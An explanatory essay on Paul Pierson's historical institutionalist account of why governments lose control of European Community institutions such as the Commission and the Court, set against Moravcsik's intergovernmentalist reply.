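# Why governments lose control of the institutions they create: the historical institutionalist account

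## The question: can governments take back powers they have delegated?

In 1957 six European governments included a clause on equal pay for women and men in the treaty founding the European Economic Community. They expected it to have no effect. Decades later the Community's court relied on that clause, and on laws that spelled out what it required, in rulings that forced several countries to change their pension systems.

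Governments often create common institutions, such as courts, commissions and agencies, and give them formal authority to act in their own name. Political scientists call this delegation. Many of these institutions do roughly what their founders wanted, but others come to do things that the member governments would not now choose, and continue for years. A gap in control is this lasting difference between what an institution does and what its member governments want. Scholars disagree about how common these gaps are, how they arise, and whether governments could close them if they tried.

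Much of the debate concerns the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, because no other international organisation has held powers over so many subjects. In an influential paper, *The Path to European Integration*, the American political scientist Paul Pierson (1994) argued that governments can start from a strong position, pursue their own interests throughout, and still end up with institutions that constrain them in ways they did not want. His approach, historical institutionalism, explains institutions more by how they develop over time than by the purposes they serve at any one moment.

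### Why governments delegate

In the standard terms, which come from economics, a principal grants authority to an agent, as when a homeowner hires a builder. The builder knows more about the work than the owner does and may have different priorities, and the owner cannot watch the work all day. In the European case, the member states are the principals and the common institutions are their agents. Pollack (1999), in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, sets out four functions that principals might want an agent to perform.

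One reason governments delegate powers is to monitor one another. Each government that signs a trade agreement gains when the others obey it, but also has some temptation to cheat. A common body that watches all of them and publicises breaches lets each member know whether the others are complying.

Agents also complete agreements that negotiators left unfinished. All but the simplest contracts have gaps, since nobody can write down in advance what each party must do in every future situation. A court can fill these gaps as disputes arise. This helps the governments, but it also means that judges will settle some questions on which the governments never took a position.

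Governments also delegate regulation, in some cases because the rules are too technical for ministers to debate line by line. Other rules need a regulator that everyone can trust, and an independent one has less incentive than a national government to be lenient with that country's firms. But this independence achieves little if governments can overrule the regulator whenever a decision hurts them, so some of the difficulty of taking a power back may be deliberate.

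The last function is setting the agenda, which matters because majority voting can fail to settle on a policy. Suppose three governments must choose among policies A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever policy the group adopts, a majority would prefer another, so if every member may make proposals, the voting could go on indefinitely. Giving only one body the right to propose stops the cycle. It also gives that body considerable influence, since it can choose which majority prevails.

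The agent may have preferences of its own, and several scholars have suggested that European officials want more integration than the governments do. Governments can set a narrow mandate at the outset, monitor the agent, and punish it through budgets, appointments or new laws. How well these tools work depends heavily on who must agree to their use.

### The European institutions and their voting rules

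The Council of Ministers is made up of ministers from the national governments. It adopts European laws, now mostly together with the Parliament. The Commission, a body of appointed officials in Brussels, has the sole right to propose most laws and checks whether member states comply with them. The Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, decides what European law requires. Its judges rule by simple majority and publish neither their votes nor any dissents. In Pierson's view, this secrecy shelters them from pressure by governments.

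The Parliament, which citizens elect directly, fits the theory of delegation least well. Pollack compared the four functions with the powers that governments actually granted in the treaties of 1957, 1986 and 1992. They matched closely for the Commission and the Court but hardly at all for the Parliament. Pollack attributes the Parliament's growing role in lawmaking and budgets to governments' concern for democratic legitimacy. Moravcsik (2018) gives a more cynical explanation in *Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe*. He suspects that governments could safely strengthen the Parliament because in the end it does not matter much, and notes that most of its gains weakened the Commission.

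The Council's two main voting rules are unanimity and qualified majority. Under unanimity, one government's objection blocks a decision. Under qualified majority voting, a measure can pass over the objections of some governments, but it needs more than a bare majority. In the 1990s, the governments of more populous countries cast more votes, and a measure needed about seven-tenths of the total.

Pollack shows that the Commission's power over legislation depends on how the voting rules combine. The Council can generally amend a Commission proposal only by unanimity. If adopting the proposal also requires unanimity, any government can veto what it dislikes, and the Commission has little or no power over the outcome. The Commission has more power when a qualified majority is enough for adoption. Suppose most governments would like a mild safety standard but would take a strict one over none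 at all, and the Commission proposes the strict one. A single government that favours the strict standard can block any amendment. The majority must then choose between the strict standard and nothing, so it adopts the Commission's proposal. The Single European Act, a 1986 treaty revision that aimed to complete the common market by 1992, extended qualified majority voting to many more subjects.

How easily governments can take back powers depends partly on whether they must change an ordinary law or revise a treaty. The treaties serve as the Community's constitution, creating its institutions and fixing their powers, while ordinary laws set policy within that framework. When governments dislike something the Commission has done under an ordinary law, they can sometimes overturn it by qualified majority. To change the Commission's mandate, they must revise the treaty, which requires the agreement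 of every member government and then ratification in every country, by parliament or by referendum. Pollack calls this the "nuclear option", effective but very hard to use. Governments can likewise respond to the Court's reading of an ordinary law by amending that law, but its reading of the treaty generally stands unless they amend the treaty.

Unanimity therefore protects each government from having to delegate a power against its will, but once the power has been delegated, it also lets any one government that likes the new arrangement stop all the others from recovering it. Pierson contrasts this with the United States, where a congressional committee needs only a simple majority to force a disobedient agency to comply.

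### Intergovernmentalism and neofunctionalism in the early 1990s

Intergovernmentalists see the Community as a place where national governments bargain over their interests, decide how far integration goes, and keep control of it. They argue that governments value their autonomy, so they delegate only under supervision and after weighing the benefits against the risk. The American scholar Robert Keohane added that if international institutions threatened governments, it would be hard to understand why those institutions exist. Research in this school concentrated on the big treaty negotiations. *Negotiating the Single European Act* (Moravcsik 1991) used historical evidence to trace that treaty to bargains among Britain, France and Germany, rather than to an alliance of the Commission, the Parliament and European business, as was commonly believed. *Why the European Union Strengthens the State*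 (Moravcsik 1994) argued that cooperation also makes national executives stronger at home. Ministers negotiate in private, know more than their critics about what was possible, and return with an agreement that parliament can only accept or refuse, so a government that seems to be handing authority to Brussels may be gaining freedom from its own legislature.

Neofunctionalists held that integration in one field creates pressures and actors that push it into others, partly beyond governments' control. The idea goes back to Haas's *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community, the first of the common institutions. A shared market in coal and steel works badly if each country keeps its own transport rules, so integrating one sector creates a reason to integrate the next, an effect Haas and others called spillover. Trade unions, firms and national officials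 begin to look to the new centre for solutions, and the centre's own staff encourage them. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, list as one of the theory's core assumptions that institutions, once established, can progressively escape their creators' control. Haas had predicted a European political community within the 1957 treaty's twelve-year transition period, but the French president, Charles de Gaulle, paralysed the Community in 1965 and 1966 by boycotting its meetings, and in the mid-1970s Haas declared the theory obsolete. Interest in it returned when integration revived in the mid-1980s. By then its defenders had largely given up the claim that integration advances automatically, and they put more weight on what the Commission and the Court did on their own initiative.

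Pierson thought intergovernmentalists were probably right that, at any single moment, governments acting together in the Council remain the central decision-makers, pursue their own interests, and keep the formal authority to rein in their agents. Neofunctionalists had collected many cases in which the Commission or the Court went further than governments liked, but their theory was incomplete because it had no convincing explanation of why governments with so much authority would put up with this.

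Critics also objected to the evidence for intergovernmentalism. Its researchers studied the grand bargains and gave little attention to the years between them, when officials and judges turn a general text into policy. They also tended to infer what governments had wanted from what governments got. An ingenious researcher can find preferences that make almost any result look intended, so the claim that governments were in control is difficult to test this way.

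Neofunctionalists wrote about unintended consequences before historical institutionalists did. Niemann and Schmitter point out that the early neofunctionalists described politicians who "stumble" from one decision to the next, short of information and under pressure of deadlines. Pierson contributes more by explaining why governments fail to correct the results once they have noticed them. He points to a combination of short time horizons, changes of government, rules that make decisions hard to reverse, and the growing losses that leaving would bring. Historical institutionalism also does not predict where integration will end. Bulmer, in *New Institutionalism, The Single Market and EU Governance*, contrasts it with both older theories, each of which, in Bulmer's reading, includes an assumption about the direction integration will take.

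### What "historical" and "institutionalist" mean

The label "historical institutionalism" was still fairly new in 1994. Pierson refers readers to *Structuring Politics*, a 1992 collection edited by Sven Steinmo, Kathleen Thelen and Frank Longstreth, and admits that the label covers a diverse body of work, much of it with little theoretical focus. The work is historical because it treats political development as a process that unfolds over time, not merely because it takes examples from the past. It is institutionalist because the effects of that process become embedded in institutions. Pierson follows the economist Douglass North in defining institutions broadly as the rules of the game in a society, which include both a court and the voting rule that protects it.

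Historical institutionalists do not all have the same picture of human behaviour. Aspinwall and Schneider, in *Same menu, seperate tables*, place Pierson among those who start from people rationally pursuing their goals and then trace the unintended consequences. Others, including Bulmer, put more stress on how institutions gradually change what people want. This difference matters for the question of control because, if thirty years of membership have changed a government's goals, it may be content with an outcome its predecessors would have fought.

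Pierson explains the approach by comparing a photograph with a moving picture. A photograph of the Community at almost any date shows governments negotiating, as intergovernmentalists describe. A film covering several decades shows governments becoming less free to act, while rules and other actors become more important. Pierson gives two examples from outside Europe. The founders of the United States designed the Senate to represent the states, whose legislatures appointed its members. Over the following century, senators gradually freed themselves from that oversight, and they were already largely independent when a constitutional amendment introduced popular election in the early 1900s. Canada's founders wanted a strongly centralised federation, partly in reaction to the American Civil War, and left to the provinces activities that seemed trivial at the time. Those activities later became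 central to social policy and economic management, and Canada is now far less centralised than the United States.

The two cases show that the way an institution works today can be a poor guide to what its designers intended. They do not quite show a gap in control as defined above, since Canadians, for example, may simply have come to like strong provinces. Showing a gap would require evidence that those with the authority to restore the original design wanted to do so and could not.

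### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about whether governments foresaw the consequences of delegating powers. A government that understood where a clause would lead and signed anyway chose the result, even if a later government regrets it, whereas one that was taken by surprise did not. A third case, important to Pierson, is a government that saw the risk but gave it little weight because the next election would come long before the consequences. Telling these cases apart requires evidence of what ministers and officials believed at the time. Both sides of the debate need this evidence, which Pierson concedes is hard to gather.

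Governments may also differ in their ability to reverse an unwelcome development by law, but the absence of a reversal is hard to interpret. When a ruling stands for twenty years, an intergovernmentalist can say that the governments were content with it, or that the judges took care to stay within what governments would accept. A historical institutionalist can reply that most governments objected but could not assemble the votes. To choose between these explanations, one has to know what the governments wanted and how many of them had to agree to a reversal.

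The remaining option is to leave. Pierson wrote in 1994 that this had become virtually unthinkable for a member state, because firms, workers and administrations had arranged their affairs around the Community and would lose heavily if the state left. Moravcsik, writing two years after Britain voted to leave, also describes withdrawal as extremely difficult in practice, but because cooperation benefits states so much that they do not want to give it up. One way to separate the two explanations is to ask whether a member state would join today if it had never belonged. If so, the benefits are enough to explain why it stays. Pierson's explanation applies to a state that would not join today and stays only because it would lose too much by leaving.

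## Pierson's account: how gaps in control open and why they stay open

Pierson published the argument as a working paper in October 1994 and as an article in *Comparative Political Studies* in 1996, and he sorted the causes differently each time. In the working paper, he names four sources of gaps in control: politicians' short time horizons, unintended consequences, changes in what governments want, and sunk costs, meaning the investments and adaptations that people make because an institution exists and would lose if it disappeared. He discusses the independent conduct of the Commission and the Court separately, in a passage on neofunctionalism. In the 1996 article, he puts that conduct first among the causes and moves sunk costs to a list of reasons why governments fail to close a gap, together with resistance by the agents and the voting rules for reversing a decision. The later arrangement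 is easier to follow, since sunk costs make unwelcome actions by a court or an agency harder to stop but don't cause them.

### How gaps open

The political scientist Terry Moe, on whose work Pierson draws, pointed out that whoever creates an agency also creates a new political actor. Governments cannot avoid this by keeping their agencies weak, because a weak agency could not do the work they want done.

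In the European Community, Commission officials benefited from organising the specialist work behind regulations. A regulation on workplace safety, for example, required committees of specialists from many countries, and the Commission coordinated the committees and combined their drafts. Ministers could object to the finished text, but they had not followed the choices that produced it. The Court's judges had a different advantage because they had to rule on the case in front of them, whereas ministers who disagreed about what a law meant could leave the matter open for years.

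An intergovernmentalist can accept all of this and still deny that governments have lost control. Lisa Martin, a scholar of international relations, argued that agents who expect punishment will stay within bounds, so a lack of visible supervision may mean that supervision is working. Governments need not watch an agent constantly if firms and interest groups will complain when it strays, an arrangement that political scientists call a fire alarm. Pierson admits that this position is hard to refute by looking at outcomes. He therefore cannot rely on the agents' independence alone, and must also explain why governments would give their agents so much freedom and why they would not respond to complaints.

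One explanation is that politicians heavily discount the long-term consequences of their decisions because voters judge them every few years. In 1981, an adviser urged David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term deficit in the American public pension system. Stockman refused to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Pierson allows for exceptions when voters have begun to care about a distant consequence, or when politicians have little reason to fear the next election.

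A minister whose first concern is re-election may knowingly favour a policy that will severely constrain the government ten years later, because someone else will then be in office. This contradicts the intergovernmentalist assumption that governments guard their sovereignty closely. Henry Clay, an early nineteenth-century speaker of the House of Representatives, and his supporters similarly introduced the committee system of the United States Congress to serve their immediate political aims. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle concluded that they could hardly have anticipated its lasting effects, let alone wanted them.

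Even governments that looked thirty years ahead would be surprised by some of the results. The Community was especially prone to unintended consequences because it dealt with nearly everything a state deals with, from farm prices to car exhausts to trade negotiations. With so many decisions to make, ministers and their staff ran short of time and information and left more to specialists. Governments examined a new treaty closely but paid less attention in the following years, when officials and judges worked out what it required. Gary Marks, who studied the Community's regional grants, called this a "dimly lit process of institutional formation". In his account, the Commission used its detailed knowledge of how the grants worked to gain influence that the British government had not anticipated.

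Other surprises came from links between policies, the effect that neofunctionalists called spillover. Kathleen McNamara, for instance, studied the connection between farm policy and money. A common price for wheat is hard to maintain when national currencies move against one another. Pierson accepts that such links matter, but they don't produce laws automatically, because somebody has to respond to the problems they cause, and several responses may be possible.

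Pierson argues that unintended effects cannot be assumed to cancel out over time like random errors, with some favouring governments and others hurting them. That assumption may be fair for the opinions of millions of voters, but not where a single effect can be very large and can shape what follows. His example is the equal-pay clause of 1957.

Lastly, governments lose elections, and their successors want different things. A new government inherits the *acquis communautaire*, the accumulated body of European law and practice. Occasionally it finds a forgotten power there that it can use, but more often earlier commitments prevent it from carrying out its own programme. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which created the European Union, let Britain and Denmark stay out of the planned single currency, but it exempted them only from new obligations and gave neither country a right to review the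 old ones.

Whether a change of government produces a loss of control depends on who the principal is. The ministers who signed a law may have got exactly what they wanted from it. Their successors' regret counts as a gap only if the principal is the state, whose government changes. Pierson treats the state as the principal, which makes gaps much easier to find.

The American Senate and the Canadian federation illustrate different causes of gaps in control. The agents' independence explains much of what happened in the Senate, where senators freed themselves by their own efforts. The Canadian provinces gained from a growth in public spending that the founders had not foreseen, so they did not have to outmanoeuvre anyone.

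### Why governments do not close them

Governments may be able to correct an unwelcome development once they notice it, but the agents have reason to oppose the correction and are often stronger by then than they were at the start. Officials who have used their freedom well have gained expertise and allies, which help them in the next round of negotiations. The Commission also controls proposals, so governments that want to repeal a European law to reduce the Commission's influence generally need the Commission to propose the repeal.

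The reversal rule, which sets how many members must agree to undo a decision, is a further obstacle, especially when it requires unanimity. Governments sometimes want a strict rule so that they can bind their successors.

Even governments that agree they want to curb the Court or the Commission may hold back because doing so could endanger the common market, on which many people now rely. A firm builds one large factory to serve the whole market, workers train for jobs that depend on it, and ministries rewrite their procedures. Pierson adds that this kind of lock-in is easy to overlook because nobody campaigns for an alternative that has become implausible, so a researcher who looks for political conflict will find none.

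The term "sunk costs" can mislead because, in economics, a sunk cost is money that someone has already spent and cannot recover, and a rational decision-maker ignores it. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, called the term unfortunate for that reason. Whatever a factory built for the common market cost, its owner has a reason to want to stay in that market because the factory still earns money there and replacing it would require a new investment.

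If the losses from switching institutions lie in the future, rational-choice theorists can include them in their calculations, which makes their approach closer to historical institutionalism than the political scientist Orfeo Fioretos suggests. In a passage quoted in a commentary at E-International Relations, he says that rational-choice theorists compare how well off a state would be under each arrangement, while historical institutionalists assume that people also weigh what they would lose by moving from one to the other.

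### Increasing returns

Pierson argues that institutions often develop through what economists call increasing returns, in which each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more attractive. As a result, an institution can become harder and harder to leave. Many economic processes instead correct themselves. When the price of oil jumps, for example, people use less of it and companies look for more, and the price comes down. Pierson reserves the phrase "path dependence" for processes with increasing returns, while other scholars use it more loosely to mean only that earlier events affect later ones.

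A standard illustration uses an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn now holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. After a second red, it is 3/4. The probability of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice the probability of three heads in a row with a fair coin.

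As the urn fills, the proportion of red balls settles, but it may settle anywhere between almost none and almost all. The first few draws have the most influence on where it settles. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, one more can change the proportion by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. An accident therefore has lasting effects if it happens early but hardly matters if it happens late. The process won't necessarily settle on the best outcome.

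In the urn, a rule produces this result. The economist W. Brian Arthur identified four conditions that can produce it for real technologies:

- Set-up costs are large. A company that has built an expensive plant can spread the cost over more output by continuing to use it.
- People learn. They become better at operating a complex system and discover improvements to it.
- Users benefit from coordination. More cars on the road attract more filling stations and repair shops, which make it more convenient to own a car.
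- Expectations adapt. People try to choose the option that they think others will choose, and by doing so they help it to win.

The economic historian Paul David used the QWERTY typewriter keyboard to argue that a technology can prevail in this way without being the best. Critics dispute that example and several others, arguing that no superior technology lost.

Douglass North argued that all four conditions also apply to institutions, and Pierson adopts his argument. They might apply to the Community in several ways. Founding a court means recruiting judges, writing procedures and winning the cooperation of national courts, and few governments would want to repeat that work. Lawyers and officials spend years learning European law. A manufacturer who follows a European product standard gains more from it when suppliers and customers follow it too. Firms that expect the common market to last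 invest accordingly, which gives their governments a reason to preserve it. North thought that the effect was strongest where many institutions and organisations had grown to fit one another, so the main harm in removing one may be the damage to the others.

Politics may be even more prone to increasing returns than markets. Political action usually requires many people to act together, so what each expects the others to do matters a great deal. Those who hold authority can also use it to change the rules in their favour, which gives them still more authority. Pierson notes that this source of increasing returns is distinct from the ones Arthur and North discussed.

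As evidence that political organisations persist, Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of large voluntary associations in the United States. Skocpol identified 58 that had at some time enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population, or more than 0.5 per cent for groups open to only one sex. In the late 1990s, 26 of them were still above the threshold. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 had stayed above it for at least five decades. Increasing returns could explain this persistence, but associations can also last because people still want what they offer, and groups that had grown so large were probably more durable than most to begin with.

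### An example with numbers

An invented example shows how exit costs and short time horizons work together. Suppose a state would now gain 2 units a year by leaving a common institution. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, which means a benefit loses about a twentieth of its value for each year of delay, 2 a year for ever is worth 2/0.05 = 40 today. A politician who counts only the next four years values the same gain at 2/1.05 + 2/1.05² + 2/1.05³ + 2/1.05⁴, or about 7. Leaving immediately costs 10, because firms and administrations have already adapted to the institution, and the cost rises by 5 every year the state stays.

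| Year | Cost of leaving | Net gain, counting all future years | Net gain, counting four years | Years one must count for leaving to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | −3 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | −13 | 15 |
| 4 | 30 | 10 | −23 | 29 |
| 6 | 40 | 0 | −33 | no number is enough |
| 8 | 50 | −10 | −43 | no number is enough |

A far-sighted state would leave immediately. It could still gain by leaving at any time before year 6, when it would break even. After that it does better to stay, even though it loses 2 units a year from the institution. The short-sighted politician never leaves, though looking just two years further ahead at the start would have reversed that decision. By year 4, leaving makes sense only to someone who looks 29 years ahead, which is longer than most political careers.

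Impatience can also lead a state to join the institution. Suppose that membership yields 3 units a year for four years before it becomes a burden. The politician counts only the four good years, which are worth about 10.6 units, and signs. But if the later losses continue forever, they amount to about 33 units when valued at the date of signing, so permanent membership leaves the state about 22 units worse off. A far-sighted government might still join, intending to leave when the good years end. Leaving would then mean a loss of 10 units, or about 8.2 at the date of signing, so the state would come out slightly ahead. This plan works only if the government in office four years later is also far-sighted.

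These results depend on the assumptions. If exit costs stopped rising at 30, a far-sighted state could always gain by leaving, however late. The example also assumes that the politician bears the whole exit cost at once and receives the benefits slowly. Pierson considers this typical of politics, where the costs of switching come early and the benefits usually go to somebody else. But if leaving were popular enough to win the next election, a short time horizon would favor leaving.

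### Why competition and learning do less in politics

Some economists doubt that increasing returns can keep anyone on a bad path for long. Oliver Williamson, whose work on transaction costs influenced many intergovernmentalists, expected competition and learning to correct mistakes. Firms with better structures replace firms with worse ones, and managers who discover an unintended consequence allow for it when they next redesign the organisation. S. J. Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis added in 1995 that investors will support a product through several unprofitable years if they expect it to succeed, because they will share in the profits.

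Competition has little effect on international institutions. A shop that serves its customers badly loses them to another shop, but no rival to the Community was ready to take over its members and do the same work more efficiently. Investors' foresight does not help much either, because investors cannot put money into a better treaty and profit when it succeeds.

Learning is harder in politics than in markets because the evidence is poor. Firms can look at prices and profits, but governments have no comparable measure for judging a common institution, and years may pass between a decision and its results. Even when something has clearly gone wrong, it may be unclear which part of a complicated system caused it. People also tend to notice facts that fit what they already believe. Governments that draw the right lesson must still change the institution's rules to reflect it, which in the Community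 could require every other government to agree.

Pierson accepts that governments learn. At Maastricht they placed tighter limits on the Commission and the Court in new fields of cooperation. But he thinks governments can restrict a new grant of power much more easily than they can recover an old one. Unlike markets, governments can also order everybody to change course at the same time. Britain used this power to introduce metric measures, which individual shops and factories could hardly have adopted one by one. Pierson regards this as a modest exception, because switching was fairly cheap and the main problem was getting everyone to move together.

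### How strong the claim is, and how to test it

Pierson still regards governments as the dominant participants in each major treaty negotiation, but they bargain within limits set by what earlier governments decided and by how firms, courts and citizens have responded since. Negotiators may hardly notice these limits. Governments can undo an outcome if it is bad enough to unite all of them, as they partly did at Maastricht after a costly ruling on pensions, but Pierson expects such cases to be rare.

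He also concedes that the account is hard to test. Intentions are hard to establish, and the account does not yet predict when politicians will have short time horizons or when unintended consequences will be common. It is often difficult to tell how much sunk costs influenced a decision. Studies that follow one field closely over several decades take a lot of work, and critics can object that the chosen field is not representative.

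The working paper has this last problem, since its evidence comes from social policy. Most observers believed that governments were firmly in control of that field, so finding gaps there makes gaps elsewhere more plausible, but it cannot show how common they are. In the 2000 article, Pierson adds that path dependence makes the problem worse, because researchers must compare whole sequences of events and usually have only a few cases. He suggests looking for evidence at intermediate stages of the process. Some parts of the account are also easier to check than others. Voting rules and changes of government are on the public record, but a minister's reasons for signing or staying often are not.

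A forecast provides another test. In May 2000 the German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, proposed a European federation with a two-chamber parliament and its own government. In *Path Dependencies in European Integration*, Holzinger and Knill (2002) doubted that this would happen, because the plan departed in many respects from how the institutions had developed. The federation did not come about. They also described integration up to that time as a process with pauses but "never a turnabout", a description that fits less well now that Britain has left.

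The forecast supports only part of Pierson's account. It suggests that established institutions are hard to replace, in this case with a more integrated system. Showing a gap in control would require evidence that governments wanted to take powers back and could not. The unanimity rule might also be enough to explain Fischer's failure without increasing returns.

### Change without reversal

Critics found the idea of path dependence too static. In the urn, the proportion of red balls settles, whereas real institutions keep changing. Pierson replied that path dependence narrows the range of possible changes but does not end change. A path can also break down when new conditions disrupt whatever had sustained it.

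Kathleen Thelen, a co-editor of *Structuring Politics*, developed a fuller answer. In a 2003 chapter, translated into French as *Comment les institutions évoluent* (Thelen, 2013), she used examples from comparative history to argue that institutions can change deeply in form and function. In later books with Wolfgang Streeck (2005) and James Mahoney (2010), she distinguished several ways this happens gradually, including layering, drift and conversion.

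Layering means adding new rules or bodies without removing the old ones. For example, governments established the European Council, the regular summit of heads of government, in 1974 alongside the existing institutions. Holzinger and Knill call its growing importance the one development that ran against the general movement towards supranational government. Governments began taking major questions to the summits, which weakened the Commission's influence over the Community's agenda. They thus recovered some control without repealing any of the Commission's formal powers.

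Drift occurs when a rule stays the same but changing circumstances alter its effect, as happened to the powers of the Canadian provinces. Conversion occurs when people put an existing rule to a new purpose, as the Court did with the equal pay clause.

Each of these kinds of change can happen without a vote to reverse anything. A government that can veto amendments to a treaty cannot veto a judgment that interprets the treaty in a new way, or stop society from changing around an old rule. Gaps can therefore open while an institution's formal powers stay the same. Governments can also narrow a gap indirectly, through layering, so a researcher who counts only formal reversals may overestimate how much control they have lost.

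*Theorising European integration* (2024), a review of research since Haas, places Pierson's 1996 article among the works that treat path dependence as a driver of integration. It also describes newer research that criticises both supranationalists and intergovernmentalists for paying too little attention to politicisation, the growth of open political conflict over Europe. Politicisation poses a problem for Pierson's claim that lock-in removes alternatives from political debate. If a party can win votes by promising to leave, leaving is back in the debate, and high exit costs will prevent it only if voters believe in those costs and care enough about them.

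## The intergovernmentalist reply: governments knew what they were giving up

In Pierson's account, governments lose control without choosing to. Intergovernmentalists reply that governments often gave it up on purpose, because others have little reason to trust a promise that a government can take back. They add that agents who look free may be holding back for fear of punishment. Governments also kept delegating for decades after seeing the results, which they would have been unlikely to do if the results had dismayed them.

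The fullest statement of this position comes from Moravcsik, in *The Choice for Europe* (1998), a history of five major negotiations between 1955 and 1991. Kleine and Pollack, in *Liberal Intergovernmentalism and Its Critics*, summarise Moravcsik's view as being that the member states were "almost always in full control" of integration. The book and a 1993 article that preceded it have drawn over fourteen thousand citations, according to Jupille and Parsons (2022), in *Was Anybody Ever a Liberal Intergovernmentalist?*

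### Why a government might want to lose control

In a 2018 restatement of the theory, Moravcsik expects governments to delegate most where each will later have a reason to evade the deal. In farm policy and money, for example, cooperation brings large gains, but each government can also gain by cheating. Governments may therefore bind themselves most tightly in some of the fields where they are most protective of their independence, which Moravcsik admits looks paradoxical at first.

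An invented example shows the reasoning. Suppose a government promises not to subsidise its car industry. In return, a neighbouring country opens its market, which is worth 3 units a year. In one year out of four the car industry is in trouble, and a subsidy would be worth 5 units to the government. If the government can overrule the body that enforces the promise, the neighbour expects it to do so and keeps its market closed. Over four years the government then gets 5 units, all from the subsidy. If it cannot overrule the enforcer, the market opens and the government gets 3 × 4 = 12. It does better when it cannot break the promise, even though it would gladly break it in the bad year. (The example leaves out retaliation by the neighbour, which might keep the government honest without any common body.)

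A researcher who studied a government in a bad year would find it objecting to a decision it could not reverse. This looks like a gap in control, even though the government would sign the same agreement again. Complaints about particular decisions are therefore weak evidence of lost control. The researcher would also need to know whether governments would abolish the institution's power if they could. Moravcsik even argues that intergovernmentalism assumes some unwanted results, because governments that never regretted a commitment would not need an institution to hold them to it.

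But credibility cannot explain every delegation, as Fritz Scharpf objected in *Review section symposium* (Wallace, Caporaso and colleagues, 1999), a set of reviews of Moravcsik's book. Governments may disagree about which technical standard to adopt for a product, but once they have chosen one, each gains by following it, so none is tempted to cheat. Scharpf argued that governments delegate such work to avoid long negotiations, which does not require an agent they cannot recall. If they later find that they cannot recall it, the need for credible promises does not explain why.

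Moravcsik has since partly accepted this criticism. He wrote in 2018 that his book had exaggerated how much governments must delegate to supranational bodies in order to cooperate, since they often managed with informal rules and regular meetings of their own ministers.

Terry Moe offers a more partisan reason for giving up control. The politicians who design an agency know that their opponents may win the next election and take charge of it. Often they can keep their opponents out only by shutting themselves out too, so, in a line Pierson quotes, they "purposely create structures that even they cannot control". The party that held office at the start benefits and its successors are left with an agency they cannot control, whereas in the car example the government that gives up control also benefits.

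Moravcsik himself described something similar in his 1994 paper on how integration strengthens national executives. He argued that ministers may welcome limits on their country's sovereignty, even if other countries give nothing in return, when those limits free them from opponents at home. Renegotiating an international agreement is slow and risky, which discourages those opponents from proposing an alternative. But the opponents face the same difficulty if they later take office, so they may lose control because of what the founders did, even if the founders were fully in control when they signed.

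### Agents that expect punishment

Lisa Martin argues that agents stay within their limits when they expect to be punished for exceeding them. Part of her argument is that close supervision takes a lot of resources, so governments may do best with very little of it.

Moravcsik argues that the European Central Bank, though highly independent on paper, could not make major policy changes during the euro crisis without the approval of the more powerful governments, especially creditors. Moravcsik (2005), in *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy*, also attributes the Court's growing caution on certain problems to political and legal limits that governments had imposed.

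However, inaction by governments remains hard to interpret. It can reflect contentment, caution by the judges, a lack of votes, or a shared fear of the disruption that a reversal would cause. The public record looks much the same in all four cases, because no government proposes an amendment that it expects to fail or does not want.

Pierson cited Peter Lange as an example of a researcher who inferred governments' wishes from the outcome. Lange tried to explain why poorer member states accepted new social rules at Maastricht that seemed to go against their interests, and proposed that they did so in return for payments. Pierson thought this might well be right, but objected that Lange gave no evidence for it.

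Better evidence would have to come from sources other than the outcome. Confidential records can show what negotiators expected before they signed, and governments' behaviour when the drawbacks appeared can show whether they were surprised. The terms on which governments next delegated power can show whether they were satisfied with the previous delegation.

### What the negotiators expected

Replying to his reviewers in 1999, Moravcsik called Pierson's version of historical institutionalism the most rigorous so far and drew three predictions from it. If Pierson was right, history should show unforeseen consequences, unexpected shifts in what governments wanted and, perhaps, powerful supranational officials. Moravcsik wrote that he had found none of these, and that most of the important changes integration caused were "foreseen, indeed intentional". For instance, governments had opened their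 markets to create larger exporters, which then supported further integration, as intended.

The claim to have found none of them is stronger than his evidence supports. In the same reply he described unintended consequences as secondary, which allows that some occurred, and accepted that Commission and Parliament officials had played a significant part in the Single European Act.

Moravcsik's best example is farm policy. Scharpf had argued that the Community's farm surpluses and high subsidies were unintended, and that governments were now trapped by them. Moravcsik replied in 2005 that ministers had known what would happen. Experts had recommended lower subsidies, but ministers rejected the advice because it was politically unpalatable, particularly in Germany. They then kept quiet in public about the consequences.

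If Moravcsik is right about the records, ministers expected the surpluses. That alone would not settle the dispute, because their choice to accept surpluses later to avoid losing votes sooner also fits Pierson's point about short time horizons.

The reviewers disagreed with Moravcsik about which records to trust. Helen Wallace thought he relied too heavily on the accounts of politicians in office, who seldom admit to confusion or give the Commission credit for an idea. Moravcsik answered that he had used memoirs and interviews mainly for facts, had preferred documents such as verbatim transcripts of cabinet meetings, and had ignored speculation after the event. By his count, the primary evidence on de Gaulle's European decisions favoured economic motives over others by about five to one, although he could find no earlier book or article that put those motives first.

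His method suits the question because public statements can mislead in either direction. A minister may deny having expected a cost, as happened with the farm surpluses, or may claim years later to have planned everything. Documents written in private before the result was known avoid both problems. Still, de Gaulle's motives for a decision are not the same as his expectations about where an institution would lead.

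Scharpf's more damaging criticism was about the choice of cases. All five were negotiations that required every government's agreement, so it was unsurprising that governments shaped the results. The book left out changes that came through the Commission's strategies and the Court's judgments, such as those in transport. Governments could not agree to liberalise transport in the 1960s, and France and Germany remained opposed in later treaty negotiations. The book describes this deadlock but does not explain how European competition law nevertheless came to cover air, road and rail transport by the 1990s.

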